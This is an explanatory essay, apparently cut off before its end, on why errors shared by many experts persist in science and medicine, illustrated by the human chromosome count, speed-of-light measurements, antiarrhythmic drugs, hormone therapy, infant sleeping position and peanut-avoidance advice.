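# Why shared expert errors persist in medicine and science, and how fast errors shared by AI research assistants might be corrected

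## Shared errors and how science is supposed to correct them

Experts in a field usually learn from the same textbooks, use the same methods and read the same papers. This lets them build on each other's work, but it also means they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. For example, biologists thought for more than thirty years that humans had 48 chromosomes, as Harper recounts in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956* (2006). In December 1955 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, counted 46.

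*The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) reported 46 chromosomes in all but four of 265 dividing cells from the lungs of four embryos. It also reported that another group, studying human liver cells the previous spring, had repeatedly counted 46 and suspended the work because they could not find all 48. Photographs already in print, including one in a 1953 book, fitted 46 better than 48. People who saw this earlier evidence had concluded that their own slides were at fault.

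A correlated error is a mistake that many judges make because they share a source, method or assumption. A judge here is any source of an answer to a question, such as a scientist, a reviewer, a clinical trial or a language model. Language models trained on much the same text may share mistakes too. Self-correction is the removal of false claims from accepted knowledge through criticism, replication and new evidence. It depends on independent checks, which are tests that do not rely on the assumption they are testing and so can fail when it is false. The liver study could have been an independent check, but its authors used the number 48 to judge the quality of their slides.

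### What the usual safeguards depend on

In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who look for faults and advise the editor. This catches mistakes the reviewer would not have made, but does much less about habits the author and reviewer share. Gelman (2025), in *Sociology of science*, reprints the psychologist Greg Francis's account of a critique he submitted in 2012. Francis had argued that the results of a paper on lucky charms looked too good to be true. The reviewer agreed that the researchers had probably left failed experiments unpublished, but said he would have done the same and advised against printing the critique.

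Replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its result holds. The new data won't have the chance quirks of the original sample, but if the second team copies a flawed design, the replication will have the same flaw. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, calls it a "perpetuated fallacy" when the discovery and the replication are both wrong.

Meta-analysis pools the results of several studies of one question, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled error bar is narrower than any single study's because the calculation treats the studies' errors as independent. If the studies share a bias, pooling narrows the error bar without removing the bias. Meta-analysis also requires the available studies to be a fair sample of all those carried out, and publication bias undermines this because studies with positive results are more likely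 to be published.

Clinical guidelines come last in the chain. A medical society or health agency convenes a panel, which reviews the evidence and recommends what practitioners should do. The panel inherits any errors that got through the earlier stages, and it adds a further check only to the extent that its members haven't all been trained to interpret the evidence in the same way.

In *Errors in Science*, published in Sensible Medicine, Jon Agley, Sarah Deemer and David Allison describe an error that passed through several of these stages. A 2023 synthesis credited school gardening with improving children's body mass index, although some of the studies behind the claim had not measured body mass index and others had found no change in it. A 2025 review then cited the synthesis as evidence. They argue that slips such as transposed digits skew results in random directions and mostly cancel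 out over many studies, but that errors do not cancel out if they make further errors more likely or come from hopes that researchers in a field share about their subject.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

The cost of shared error has a simple formula. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity. Each judge's error has variance s² (a measure of its typical size, squared), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divides by n²:

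variance of the average = [ns² + n(n−1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1−r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the term (1−r)/n toward zero but doesn't change r, so the variance never falls below rs², the part of the error the judges share.

A group of m fully independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With 100 experts and a modest correlation of r = 0.2, m = 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding 900 more experts of the same kind raises m only to 4.98, and no number of them can raise it above 1/r, or 5. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 with the original 100 experts raises m to 9.2. Adding one dissenter who uses a different method can therefore help more than adding many similar experts,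 even if the dissenter is individually a bit less reliable.

Observers cannot detect a shared error from how closely the experts agree, because the spread among the experts' answers reflects only the errors they do not share. An error bar computed from that spread in the usual way is therefore too small, by a factor of about five in the example of 100 experts.

The size of r in practice is hard to establish. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects correlations between experts' judgments from earlier studies, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. But these are correlations between opinions, and competent people's opinions should correlate because they are tracking the same facts. The r in the formula is the correlation between errors only, and could be a good deal lower. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the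 strongest influence on agreement between judges is how much the pieces of information they all rely on overlap with one another.

Voting has the same problem as averaging. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two answers, in which votes are independent and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. He proved that the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. With 101 such voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

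Even with a secret ballot, the votes of people who have never met are not independent if they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists all of these as common causes of votes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines the case of shared evidence. If you know that a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors have voted to acquit, you should expect the eleventh to acquit as well, because the evidence appears to be misleading. In their model, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If one body of evidence in ten misleads, an infinitely large jury is wrong one time in ten. Shared evidence therefore lowers the limit on accuracy, whereas in earlier models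 where some jurors merely follow others, and the correlation is not too high, the majority still reaches certainty, only more slowly.

### Clustering in the physical constants

Physics has unusually good records for testing these ideas, because physicists publish an error bar with each value and later measurements show whether it was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, found that the error bars were often too narrow. According to Robin Hanson's summary of their figures on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98 percent confidence interval, when only 2 percent should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

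One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was off by 0.6 percent, three times its stated standard deviation, because Millikan used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Measuring more oil drops would have reproduced the error if he had analyzed them with the same viscosity.

The speed of light is a stranger case because different methods agreed on a value that was too low. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, begins with a 1935 rotating-mirror measurement of 299,774 ± 6 kilometers per second. Experimenters using a different, electrical technique then obtained 299,771 twice and 299,776 once. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 ± 4. The modern figure is higher by about 17 kilometers per second, or about four of Birge's standard deviations.

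In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results, from six investigators using four methods, and noted that they had agreed about twice as well as their error bars predicted. His explanation was that a new apparatus always gives bad numbers at first, so the experimenter hunts for faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, and then stops. This is an inference from the pattern, since nobody caught the experimenters doing it. But it accounts for the excessive agreement, which separate errors in four methods would be unlikely to produce. It also implies that using several methods doesn't guarantee independent results when everyone knows what answer to expect.

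Birge himself had a part in this. He had proposed the same value and error bar in 1934, partly from preliminary data. He got the ± 6 for the rotating-mirror result by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The full data gave ± 13.3, which would have put today's value only 1.3 standard deviations from that result.

The correction came largely from people working on other problems. Engineers using radar to guide aircraft in the Second World War found that the official speed of light gave wrong distances. After the war Carl Aslakson, who was trying to make radar accurate enough for land surveying, compared radar distances with ground surveys, ruled out the equipment faults he could think of, and as a last resort solved for the speed of light. He got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair, in a separate analysis at the Army Map Service, had got 299,792.3 km/s. The ground surveys did not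 depend on any assumed speed of light, so comparing them with radar distances could show that the official value was wrong.

The problem is not limited to early instruments. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to find how often two measurements of the same thing differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve and uncertainties were estimated well, this would happen in fewer than one in a million pairs. It happened in about 2 percent of pairs in medicine and in particle physics, and in 12 percent where laboratories measured the same item without knowing the expected value or each other's results. The rate may have been higher for these blinded laboratories because known answers pull results together elsewhere, but the quantities differ too much to be sure. Because Bailey's method counts disagreements, it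 cannot detect an error that every laboratory shares.

### Whether correction happens by itself

In the traditional view, which Ioannidis traces to the sociologist Robert Merton, science treats no claim as beyond question, so replication eventually exposes any error. Ioannidis objects that the replication may never happen, or may share the original bias. He sorted published positive findings in psychology by whether the discovery was right and what happened next, and roughly estimated the share in each category.

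| | Replication correct | Replication wrong | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery correct | Optimal: 1% or less | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Discovery wrong | Self-correcting: 1% or less | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The large numbers on the right of the table come from a short calculation. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With statistical power of 35 percent (the probability that a study detects an effect that exists), they detect 35 of the true ones. With the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of 80 positive findings, or 56 percent, are wrong, and almost nobody has tried to repeat them. That one hypothesis in ten is true is an assumption, and Ioannidis allows that unchallenged fallacies might make up anywhere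 from 30 to 95 percent of findings, depending on the subfield. The table is more useful for showing how correction can fail than for estimating how often it does. His list of obstacles to correction is better supported. It includes editors and reviewers who look down on replications, data that nobody outside the team can obtain, and studies too small to detect the effects they test for.

Others accept much of this but are more hopeful. Agley and his co-authors in Sensible Medicine say that correction takes deliberate work, but they expect the gardening literature to be corrected eventually. They also believe that science has become more rigorous, though they admit they cannot prove it. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, treats accuracy as something physicists achieve gradually by correcting errors. The speed of light is a fair example in support of this more hopeful view,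 since physicists found the mistake within about fifteen years.

Ioannidis grants that credibility will probably improve over a long enough period, but he objects that we have little evidence about how long that period must be. The disagreement is then mostly about time. History can help with it, but we know only about the errors that somebody eventually caught.

### Three lags

The delay in correcting a shared error has three parts with different causes. The detection lag runs from wide acceptance of the error to the first strong evidence against it. The acceptance lag runs from that evidence to a change in expert consensus or official guidance. The practice lag runs from that change until practitioners change what they do.

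For the speed of light, one might count from the 1935 result and take Louis Essen's 1947 measurement of 299,793 km/s as the first strong contrary evidence, which gives a detection lag of twelve years. An international radio union adopted a corrected value in 1957, so the acceptance lag was ten years. But two leading specialists, weighing the data available in 1952, had already rejected every value older than Aslakson's, and by that standard the acceptance lag was five years. The practice lag was negative, because radar engineers had replaced the official number during the war, before Essen's measurement. Choosing such dates always involves some judgment, which can double or halve a lag.

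A belief later found false may have been reasonable when people held it, so a long lag is not proof of foolishness either. According to the magazine Distillations, guesses at the human chromosome number ranged from 8 to 64 before Theophilus Painter worked out a better way of counting in 1923. His count of 48 was an advance. Tjio and Levan wrote that earlier techniques had made counting human chromosomes extremely difficult, and their work built on a method for spreading the chromosomes apart that T. C. Hsu had published only in 1952. For most of those thirty years, then, biologists were partly waiting for a better technique, though the old photographs that fitted 46 suggest that this was not the only reason the error lasted.

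## Medical practices adopted before they were tested

Unlike biologists, who had to wait for a better way to count chromosomes, doctors have had a good way to test treatments since the 1940s. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets a comparison such as a placebo. Yet doctors often adopt a treatment years before anyone runs such a trial. If the trial then shows that the established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, researchers call the finding a medical reversal.

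According to Bolder (2022), a reversed practice often begins with a convincing biological explanation of why it should work. Early evidence then seems to support it, perhaps from a few case studies or an observational study, which compares people who happened to take the treatment with people who did not. Many early studies also measure a surrogate, which is easier to measure than the outcome patients care about and is supposed to predict it. UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion* gives the example of bone density, which stands in for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs. Doctors start prescribing the treatment, guideline panels endorse it and medical schools teach it. By then most of the people qualified to judge the treatment have learned the same reason for believing in it.

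Experience doesn't correct errors about whether a treatment works, because a doctor never sees what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. The treatment seems to have worked when the patient recovers, and a death seems to show only that the illness was too severe.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s cardiologists, who treated the extra beats as a surrogate for death, found that the anesthetic lidocaine suppressed irregular beats. It seemed obvious to them that drugs of this kind would save lives, as the cardiologist John Hampton recalls in an article for the James Lind Library.

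Early trials gave this idea little support. According to the NIH registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta-blockers reduced deaths, possibly through their other effects on the heart, but no other drug for irregular heartbeats had shown a significant benefit. Most of the trials were small, so believers could blame the poor results on the trials' size, the doses or the choice of patients. Two newer drugs, flecainide and encainide, reached the US market in 1986 and 1987. Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that by April 1989 their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, and that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause irregular rhythms themselves.

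The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US government, began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Investigators first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these were randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. This made CAST an independent check on the surrogate, because nobody could blame a failure to save lives on a failure to suppress the extra beats.

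The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) showed that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped testing both drugs in April 1989. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

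Doctors could hardly have noticed this on their own. The NIH entry gives the usual death rate in the year after a heart attack as 8 to 15 percent, so 7.7 percent in ten months would have looked normal. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have expected one or two deaths in that time, and could not have known that there would probably have been one or none without the drugs. Drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, write that even these data gave no indication of the danger, and they credit the discovery to CAST's randomized, placebo-controlled design.

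People who share an assumption can dismiss even a randomized trial that contradicts it. In 1980 Hampton and his colleagues tested a related drug, lorcainide, to see whether it suppressed irregular beats after a heart attack. It did, but 9 of the 48 patients on the drug died, against 1 of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in fifty. The researchers still attributed the gap to chance, because they had not planned to study deaths and the overall death rate, about 10 percent, was what they had expected. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993. Hampton now thinks the drug probably caused the extra deaths, though he says nobody can know.

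The number of people the drugs killed outside the trials is disputed. In the book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore compared the toll to that of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues looked for the deaths in US national statistics in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997). They found that coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no bump while sales of the drugs were high, and concluded that the data easily exclude 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But they also found that the newer drugs had not enlarged the overall market, which suggests that these drugs partly replaced older ones of the same class. If the older drugs were harmful too, the switch would have had little effect on national death rates.

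### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s more than one in four US women took estrogen, alone or with a progestin, according to *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025). The hormones relieved symptoms of menopause, but doctors and patients also assumed that they would prevent heart disease and dementia. The review *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* traces much of the enthusiasm to the Nurses' Health Study, an observational study whose early data suggested that estrogen protected the heart. In such a study, women who choose hormones may already be healthier or better off than those who don't, so a difference that existed before treatment can be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

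The first large warning came in 1998 from a trial of women who already had heart disease. Hormones did not reduce their coronary events overall and seemed to increase them in the first year, according to *Hormone replacement therapy and cardiovascular risk in postmenopausal women*. The Women's Health Initiative, which began in 1993, tested whether hormones could prevent disease in women aged 50 to 79, most of them healthy. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the investigators stopped the trial of estrogen plus progestin in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the women taking it had more cardiovascular disease and cancer. A parallel trial of estrogen alone ran until 2004 and found no significant increase in coronary heart disease. Prescriptions fell sharply after the 2002 results, among younger women as well as older ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration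 (FDA) put its most serious warning on all estrogen drugs.

Critics soon argued that the trial had tested the wrong women. The *Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* (2024) notes that over two-thirds were at least 60 and few were within ten years of menopause. Hormone users in the Nurses' Health Study were closer to menopause and had more symptoms. This difference led to the "timing hypothesis", which holds that estrogen protects arteries that are still fairly healthy but does little good, or even does harm, once they are diseased. If the hypothesis is correct, the observational study and the trial may both have been roughly right about the women they studied.

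The evidence that starting hormones early protects the heart is mixed. Among women in the Women's Health Initiative who started before 60 or within ten years of menopause, estrogen alone was associated with a 41 percent lower rate of coronary heart disease (confidence interval 10 to 62 percent lower). For the combined pills, the rate was 24 percent lower, but the interval ran from 50 percent lower to 16 percent higher. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* gives these figures and notes that they come from analyses made after the fact, which are more likely to turn up chance patterns than planned ones. A later trial, ELITE, found that estradiol, a form of estrogen, slowed artery disease in women who started within six years of menopause but not in those who started after ten. Another trial, KEEPS, gave hormones to women within three years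 of their last period and found no apparent effect on the thickness of their artery walls, according to *Menopause and vascular endothelial health*. Both trials measured the state of the arteries rather than heart attacks, so the case for early treatment again relies on a surrogate. An exception is the Danish DOPS trial, which found fewer cardiovascular events and deaths over 16 years among women who started early.

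In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed label. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, told reporters that hormone therapy could do more for women's health than almost any other modern medication. JoAnn Manson, one of the researchers whose work had led to the original warning, welcomed the new label but told Perrone that the evidence for overall health benefits was less conclusive than Makary had suggested. Makary had invited a dozen doctors and researchers, who overwhelmingly supported hormone therapy, rather than convene one of the agency's standing advisory committees.

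The reversal therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Hormones do not prevent heart disease in postmenopausal women as a group, and guidelines still advise against starting them for prevention after age 60 or more than ten years after menopause. It is still unclear whether they prevent heart attacks in women who start at 50, and only a large trial of such women that counts heart attacks is likely to settle the question.

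### Laying infants on their fronts

Advice on infants' sleeping positions spread in the same way as medical practices that were later reversed. The change in this advice was not a medical reversal in the strict sense, because nobody has tested sleeping positions in a randomized trial with sudden death as the outcome. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets published between 1940 and 2002 and compared it with the evidence available at the time.

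In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of infants thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, though most infants then slept in other positions. The state health department began to warn parents against putting babies to sleep face down. A year later a pediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed did not fall unless he used a rubber sheet. He concluded that the infants who died had not suffocated. His experiment cast doubt on Abramson's explanation but not on his observation about sleeping position, yet the campaign soon ended.

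Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, a popular manual for parents, recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in its 1956 edition. Spock reasoned that a baby on its back might choke on vomit, or flatten one side of its head by always turning it the same way. Other writers repeated this, and books kept recommending the front until 1988, though many also approved of other positions. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit. They call the advice extrapolation from untested theory, which also describes later advice to keep peanuts away from infants.

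By 1970 two research groups had compared the sleeping positions of infants who died suddenly with those of healthy infants. Nobody pooled their results at the time. Gilbert and colleagues later did, and found that the odds of sudden death were 2.9 times as high for infants on their fronts as for infants on their backs (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The second study's author doubted his own result because it was significant for the infants' usual position but not for the position they were found in. Another researcher reported that 85 percent of victims in a large US study had lain on their fronts, and said that this was normal for the community, but gave no figures for healthy infants. No new study of the question was published between 1970 and 1986, although several groups were collecting data.

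The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk of sudden infant death for other reasons. While experts recommended front sleeping, infants who slept on their fronts came disproportionately from these lower-risk families, which partly masked the danger. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of death were about three times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping. In later studies, when mostly higher-risk families still put infants to sleep on their fronts, the odds were about seven times as high. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect, but say that biased reporting by parents may explain some of the difference. If the risk had been smaller, an observational study could have missed it altogether.

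British authorities launched a "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against putting infants to sleep on their fronts in 1992. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries. To estimate the deaths caused by the delay, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that earlier advice would have held the rate in England and Wales at its post-campaign level of 0.6 per 1,000 births from 1974 on. This gives 11,000 excess deaths by 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They estimated at least 50,000 more in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude, and it rests on the assumption that the change in sleeping position caused the whole fall. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) notes that some of the later decline in the United States may reflect doctors recording similar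 deaths under other causes. But relabeling probably does not explain most of the drop right after the campaigns, because it was so sudden and widespread.

Any one doctor would still see very few of these deaths. With roughly 650,000 births a year in England and Wales, twelve extra deaths a week is about one per thousand babies.

The evidence available in 1970 may not have been enough. It consisted of two observational studies with a wide margin of error, and Gilbert and colleagues knew in hindsight which risk factor to look at. When they compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the result did not become significant until 1986. The acceptance lag in Britain was 21 years counting from 1970, but only five counting from 1986. The earlier date is fairer for judging whether to keep recommending front sleeping, since the evidence for recommending it was even weaker. At the least,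 as Gilbert and colleagues argue, a review in the early 1970s should have prompted researchers to publish more studies sooner.

### Counting reversals

Three cases cannot show how common such errors are. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched systematically for reversals. They read all 7,036 original articles published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Some of the same researchers had already covered the earlier years of the *New England Journal*. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice among the 7,036 articles.

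Two reviewers independently coded each trial, and a third settled disagreements. A practice counted as established if guidelines recommended it or if the team could show that doctors or patients used it outside research. A result counted as negative if the practice missed the trial's main goal, or failed to beat an earlier or lesser standard on an outcome such as death or quality of life. Of the 3,017 trials, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,229 tested established ones with positive or inconclusive results. This left 415 tentative reversals. The team then looked for a systematic review (a structured survey of all the relevant studies) of each practice, and dropped 19 cases that a review contradicted. The remaining 396 reversals made up 13 percent of the trials and covered almost every branch of medicine.

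| Medical field | Reversals | Type of practice | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 80 (20%) | Medication | 129 (33%) |
| Public health and prevention | 48 (12%) | Procedure | 81 (20%) |
| Critical care | 45 (11%) | Vitamins, supplements and food | 53 (13%) |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 36 (9%) | Device | 35 (9%) |
| Neurology and neurosurgery | 25 (6%) | Organization of care | 30 (8%) |
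| All others | 162 (41%) | All others | 68 (17%) |

National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed clots in the deep veins, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The wearers also had more adverse events. In another trial, people in a weight-loss program who used a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kilograms over two years, while those who used only a website lost 5.9 kilograms.

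Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, or 53 percent. The reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for 78. They counted a review as confirmation only if it included the trial in question, so the confirmations are not wholly independent of the trials.

The 13 percent is a share of all 3,017 trials, including tests of new practices, which could not have been reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24 percent. In the earlier survey of the *New England Journal*, 40 percent of the articles that tested an established practice found evidence of a reversal, according to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*. The rate evidently depends a good deal on which journals and articles one counts, so the 13 percent does not measure how much of medicine is wrong.

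None of these figures comes from a random sample of what doctors do. Researchers mostly test practices that somebody doubts, and seldom run trials of treatments such as surgery for a ruptured appendix or insulin for type 1 diabetes. Leading journals may also prefer results that overturn a practice. Both habits would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate in medicine as a whole. But researchers may never test a practice that everyone believes in, and a shared error would be hardest to see there. It is therefore unknown whether these figures overstate or understate the overall error rate.

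### Whether some reversals are overcalled

The journal's reviewers asked Herrera-Perez and colleagues whether their definition of a reversal was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been widely used. They called this a fair point. In their published reply, they also acknowledged that they had not formally assessed the quality of the systematic reviews and had relied on those reviews for judgments about the quality of individual trials.

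A more basic problem is that a trial can fail to find a benefit that exists. One of the listed reversals concerns regular mammograms for women in their forties. The trial behind it followed 160,921 women for nearly 11 years and found 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer in the group invited for screening. The confidence interval ran from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more, so the result was not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a useful benefit. Another listed reversal, on the sleeping pill zopiclone, is based on a trial that compared 16 people taking the pill with 12 on placebo and 18 in behavioral therapy. A trial that small could easily have missed a real effect.

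Researchers commonly plan trials with 80 or 90 percent statistical power. If all 1,644 trials of established practices had 80 percent power, and every practice worked as well as the researchers hoped, about 330 of the trials would still have missed the benefit. It is unrealistic to assume that every practice worked, and CAST and the stocking trial found harm that low power cannot explain. But the calculation is a good reason to put more weight on the 209 reversals that systematic reviews confirmed, about one in eight of the trials of established practices.

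Vinay Prasad, the oncologist who led the project, worries more about the habits that make reversals necessary than about overcalling them. He told the public radio station WRVO (2018) that the root of the problem is people's eagerness to accept new therapies before anyone has done the necessary studies. It is then hard to get agreement to test a therapy already in use, the test takes years, and doctors may not believe the result. Commercial incentives probably add to the delay. Companies were the sole funders of only 9 percent of the trials that found reversals, although industry paid for 35 to 49 percent of registered trials in roughly the same period.

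Prasad and his co-authors want researchers to test treatments before they spread, but patients would then wait longer for the treatments that do work. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a later study of cancer journals by the same group, acknowledges that early access benefits patients if trials later show that the treatment works.

The claim that doctors abandon reversed practices slowly and with resistance fits some cases better than others. Sales of flecainide and encainide fell by 75 percent after CAST, and hormone prescriptions dropped immediately after the 2002 trial. Both trials had found serious harm, and the CAST results were on the front page of the *New York Times* within days. Patients and doctors have much less reason to stop a familiar treatment quickly when a trial finds only that it doesn't work.

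## Dietary guidance: peanut avoidance and dietary fat

Official dietary advice can spread a mistake far beyond doctors' offices. When a government agency or medical society publishes one committee's judgment as a guideline, medical schools teach it, hospital and school kitchens plan menus around it, food companies design products and labels to fit it, and funders are more likely to pay for research that builds on it. If all 67,000 members of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) follow its advice on a question, their agreement counts as only one independent judgment.

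A mistaken guideline can also remove the variation in diet that would reveal the mistake. Researchers find out whether a food is harmful by comparing people who eat it with people who don't. If a share p of the people in a study eat the food, the study's precision is proportional to p(1−p), which is highest when half of them do. If only 5 percent do, the study needs about five times as many people to be equally precise. The few who ignore the advice may also be unusual in other ways, as women who chose hormone therapy may have been. A randomized trial avoids that problem, but its control group often gets the recommended diet. If the diet being tested follows the same recommendation, the trial cannot show that the recommendation is wrong.

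### Keeping peanuts away from infants

In 2000 the AAP advised parents of children at high risk of food allergies to delay cow's milk until age 1, eggs until age 2, and peanuts, tree nuts and fish until age 3. Doctors believed that avoiding a food early in life made children less likely to become allergic to it. Contemporary Pediatrics notes that many pediatricians also gave some version of this advice to lower-risk families, although the AAP had not recommended that. Britain issued similar advice about peanuts in 1998 and withdrew it in 2009, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*.

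The AAP backed away from its advice before any trial had shown it was harmful. Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* that the AAP's 2008 report found no convincing evidence for delaying peanut but did not tell parents what to do instead. Many parents kept delaying peanut. *Early Introduction of Food Allergens and Risk of Developing Food Allergy* examined 770 infants who had been in hospital with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, between 2011 and 2014. By their first birthday, 82 percent had eaten egg, but fewer than 30 percent had eaten peanut. Eight children, none of whom had eaten peanut as infants, developed a likely peanut allergy. This hints that early feeding protects children, but with so few cases it could be chance.

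A stronger clue came from comparing Jewish children in Britain and Israel, who have similar ancestry. The rate of peanut allergy was ten times higher in the British children, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (2026). Israeli infants commonly ate peanut snacks by about seven months, while British infants usually ate no peanut in their first year. If Israeli parents had also kept peanuts away from infants, researchers could not have made this comparison. But the two countries differ in other ways too, so it took a trial to settle whether eating peanut early prevents the allergy.

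The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial, published in 2015, enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The avoidance advice was meant to protect such children. The researchers excluded another 76 infants whose skin tests reacted strongly to peanut, because they were probably already allergic. They randomly assigned the 640 enrolled infants either to avoid peanut until age five or to eat about 24 grams of peanuts a week, spread over at least three servings. They tested for allergy by feeding the children peanut under supervision.

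The old advice to avoid peanut was the opposite of what high-risk infants needed. By age five, 17.2 percent of the children assigned to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2 percent of those assigned to eat it. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* puts the reduction at 81 percent, or one allergy prevented for every seven infants. Among infants who had already reacted slightly to peanut in the skin test, 35 percent of those who avoided it became allergic, compared with 10 percent of those who ate it, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025).

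Official bodies accepted the result quickly. Several organizations issued interim guidance in August 2015, and a US federal panel recommended introducing peanut early in 2017. The detection lag, counted from the AAP's advice in 2000, was 15 years, and the acceptance lag was at most two. Practice has changed more slowly. In a survey by Gupta and colleagues, only 29 percent of pediatricians fully followed the 2017 guidelines. In a national survey in 2022, 17 percent of parents had introduced peanut before seven months and 59 percent before the first birthday.

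### Whether the new advice has reduced allergies

*Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley et al., 2025) compared allergy diagnoses in the health records of about 125,000 US children up to age three. The children had entered the records before the 2015 guidance, after it, or around and after the 2017 guidelines. The AAP announced that peanut allergy had fallen by 27.2 percent, while other reports gave 43 percent. Both figures are correct, but they compare different periods and use different minimum lengths of observation.

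| Diagnosis | Compared with the period before 2015 | Minimum observation | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | After 2015 guidance | Two years | 0.92% | 0.67% | 27% |
| Peanut allergy | After 2015 guidance | One year | 0.79% | 0.53% | 33% |
| Peanut allergy | After 2017 guidelines | One year | 0.79% | 0.45% | 43% |
| Any food allergy | After 2015 guidance | Two years | 1.98% | 1.23% | 38% |
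| Any food allergy | After 2015 guidance | One year | 1.46% | 1.02% | 30% |
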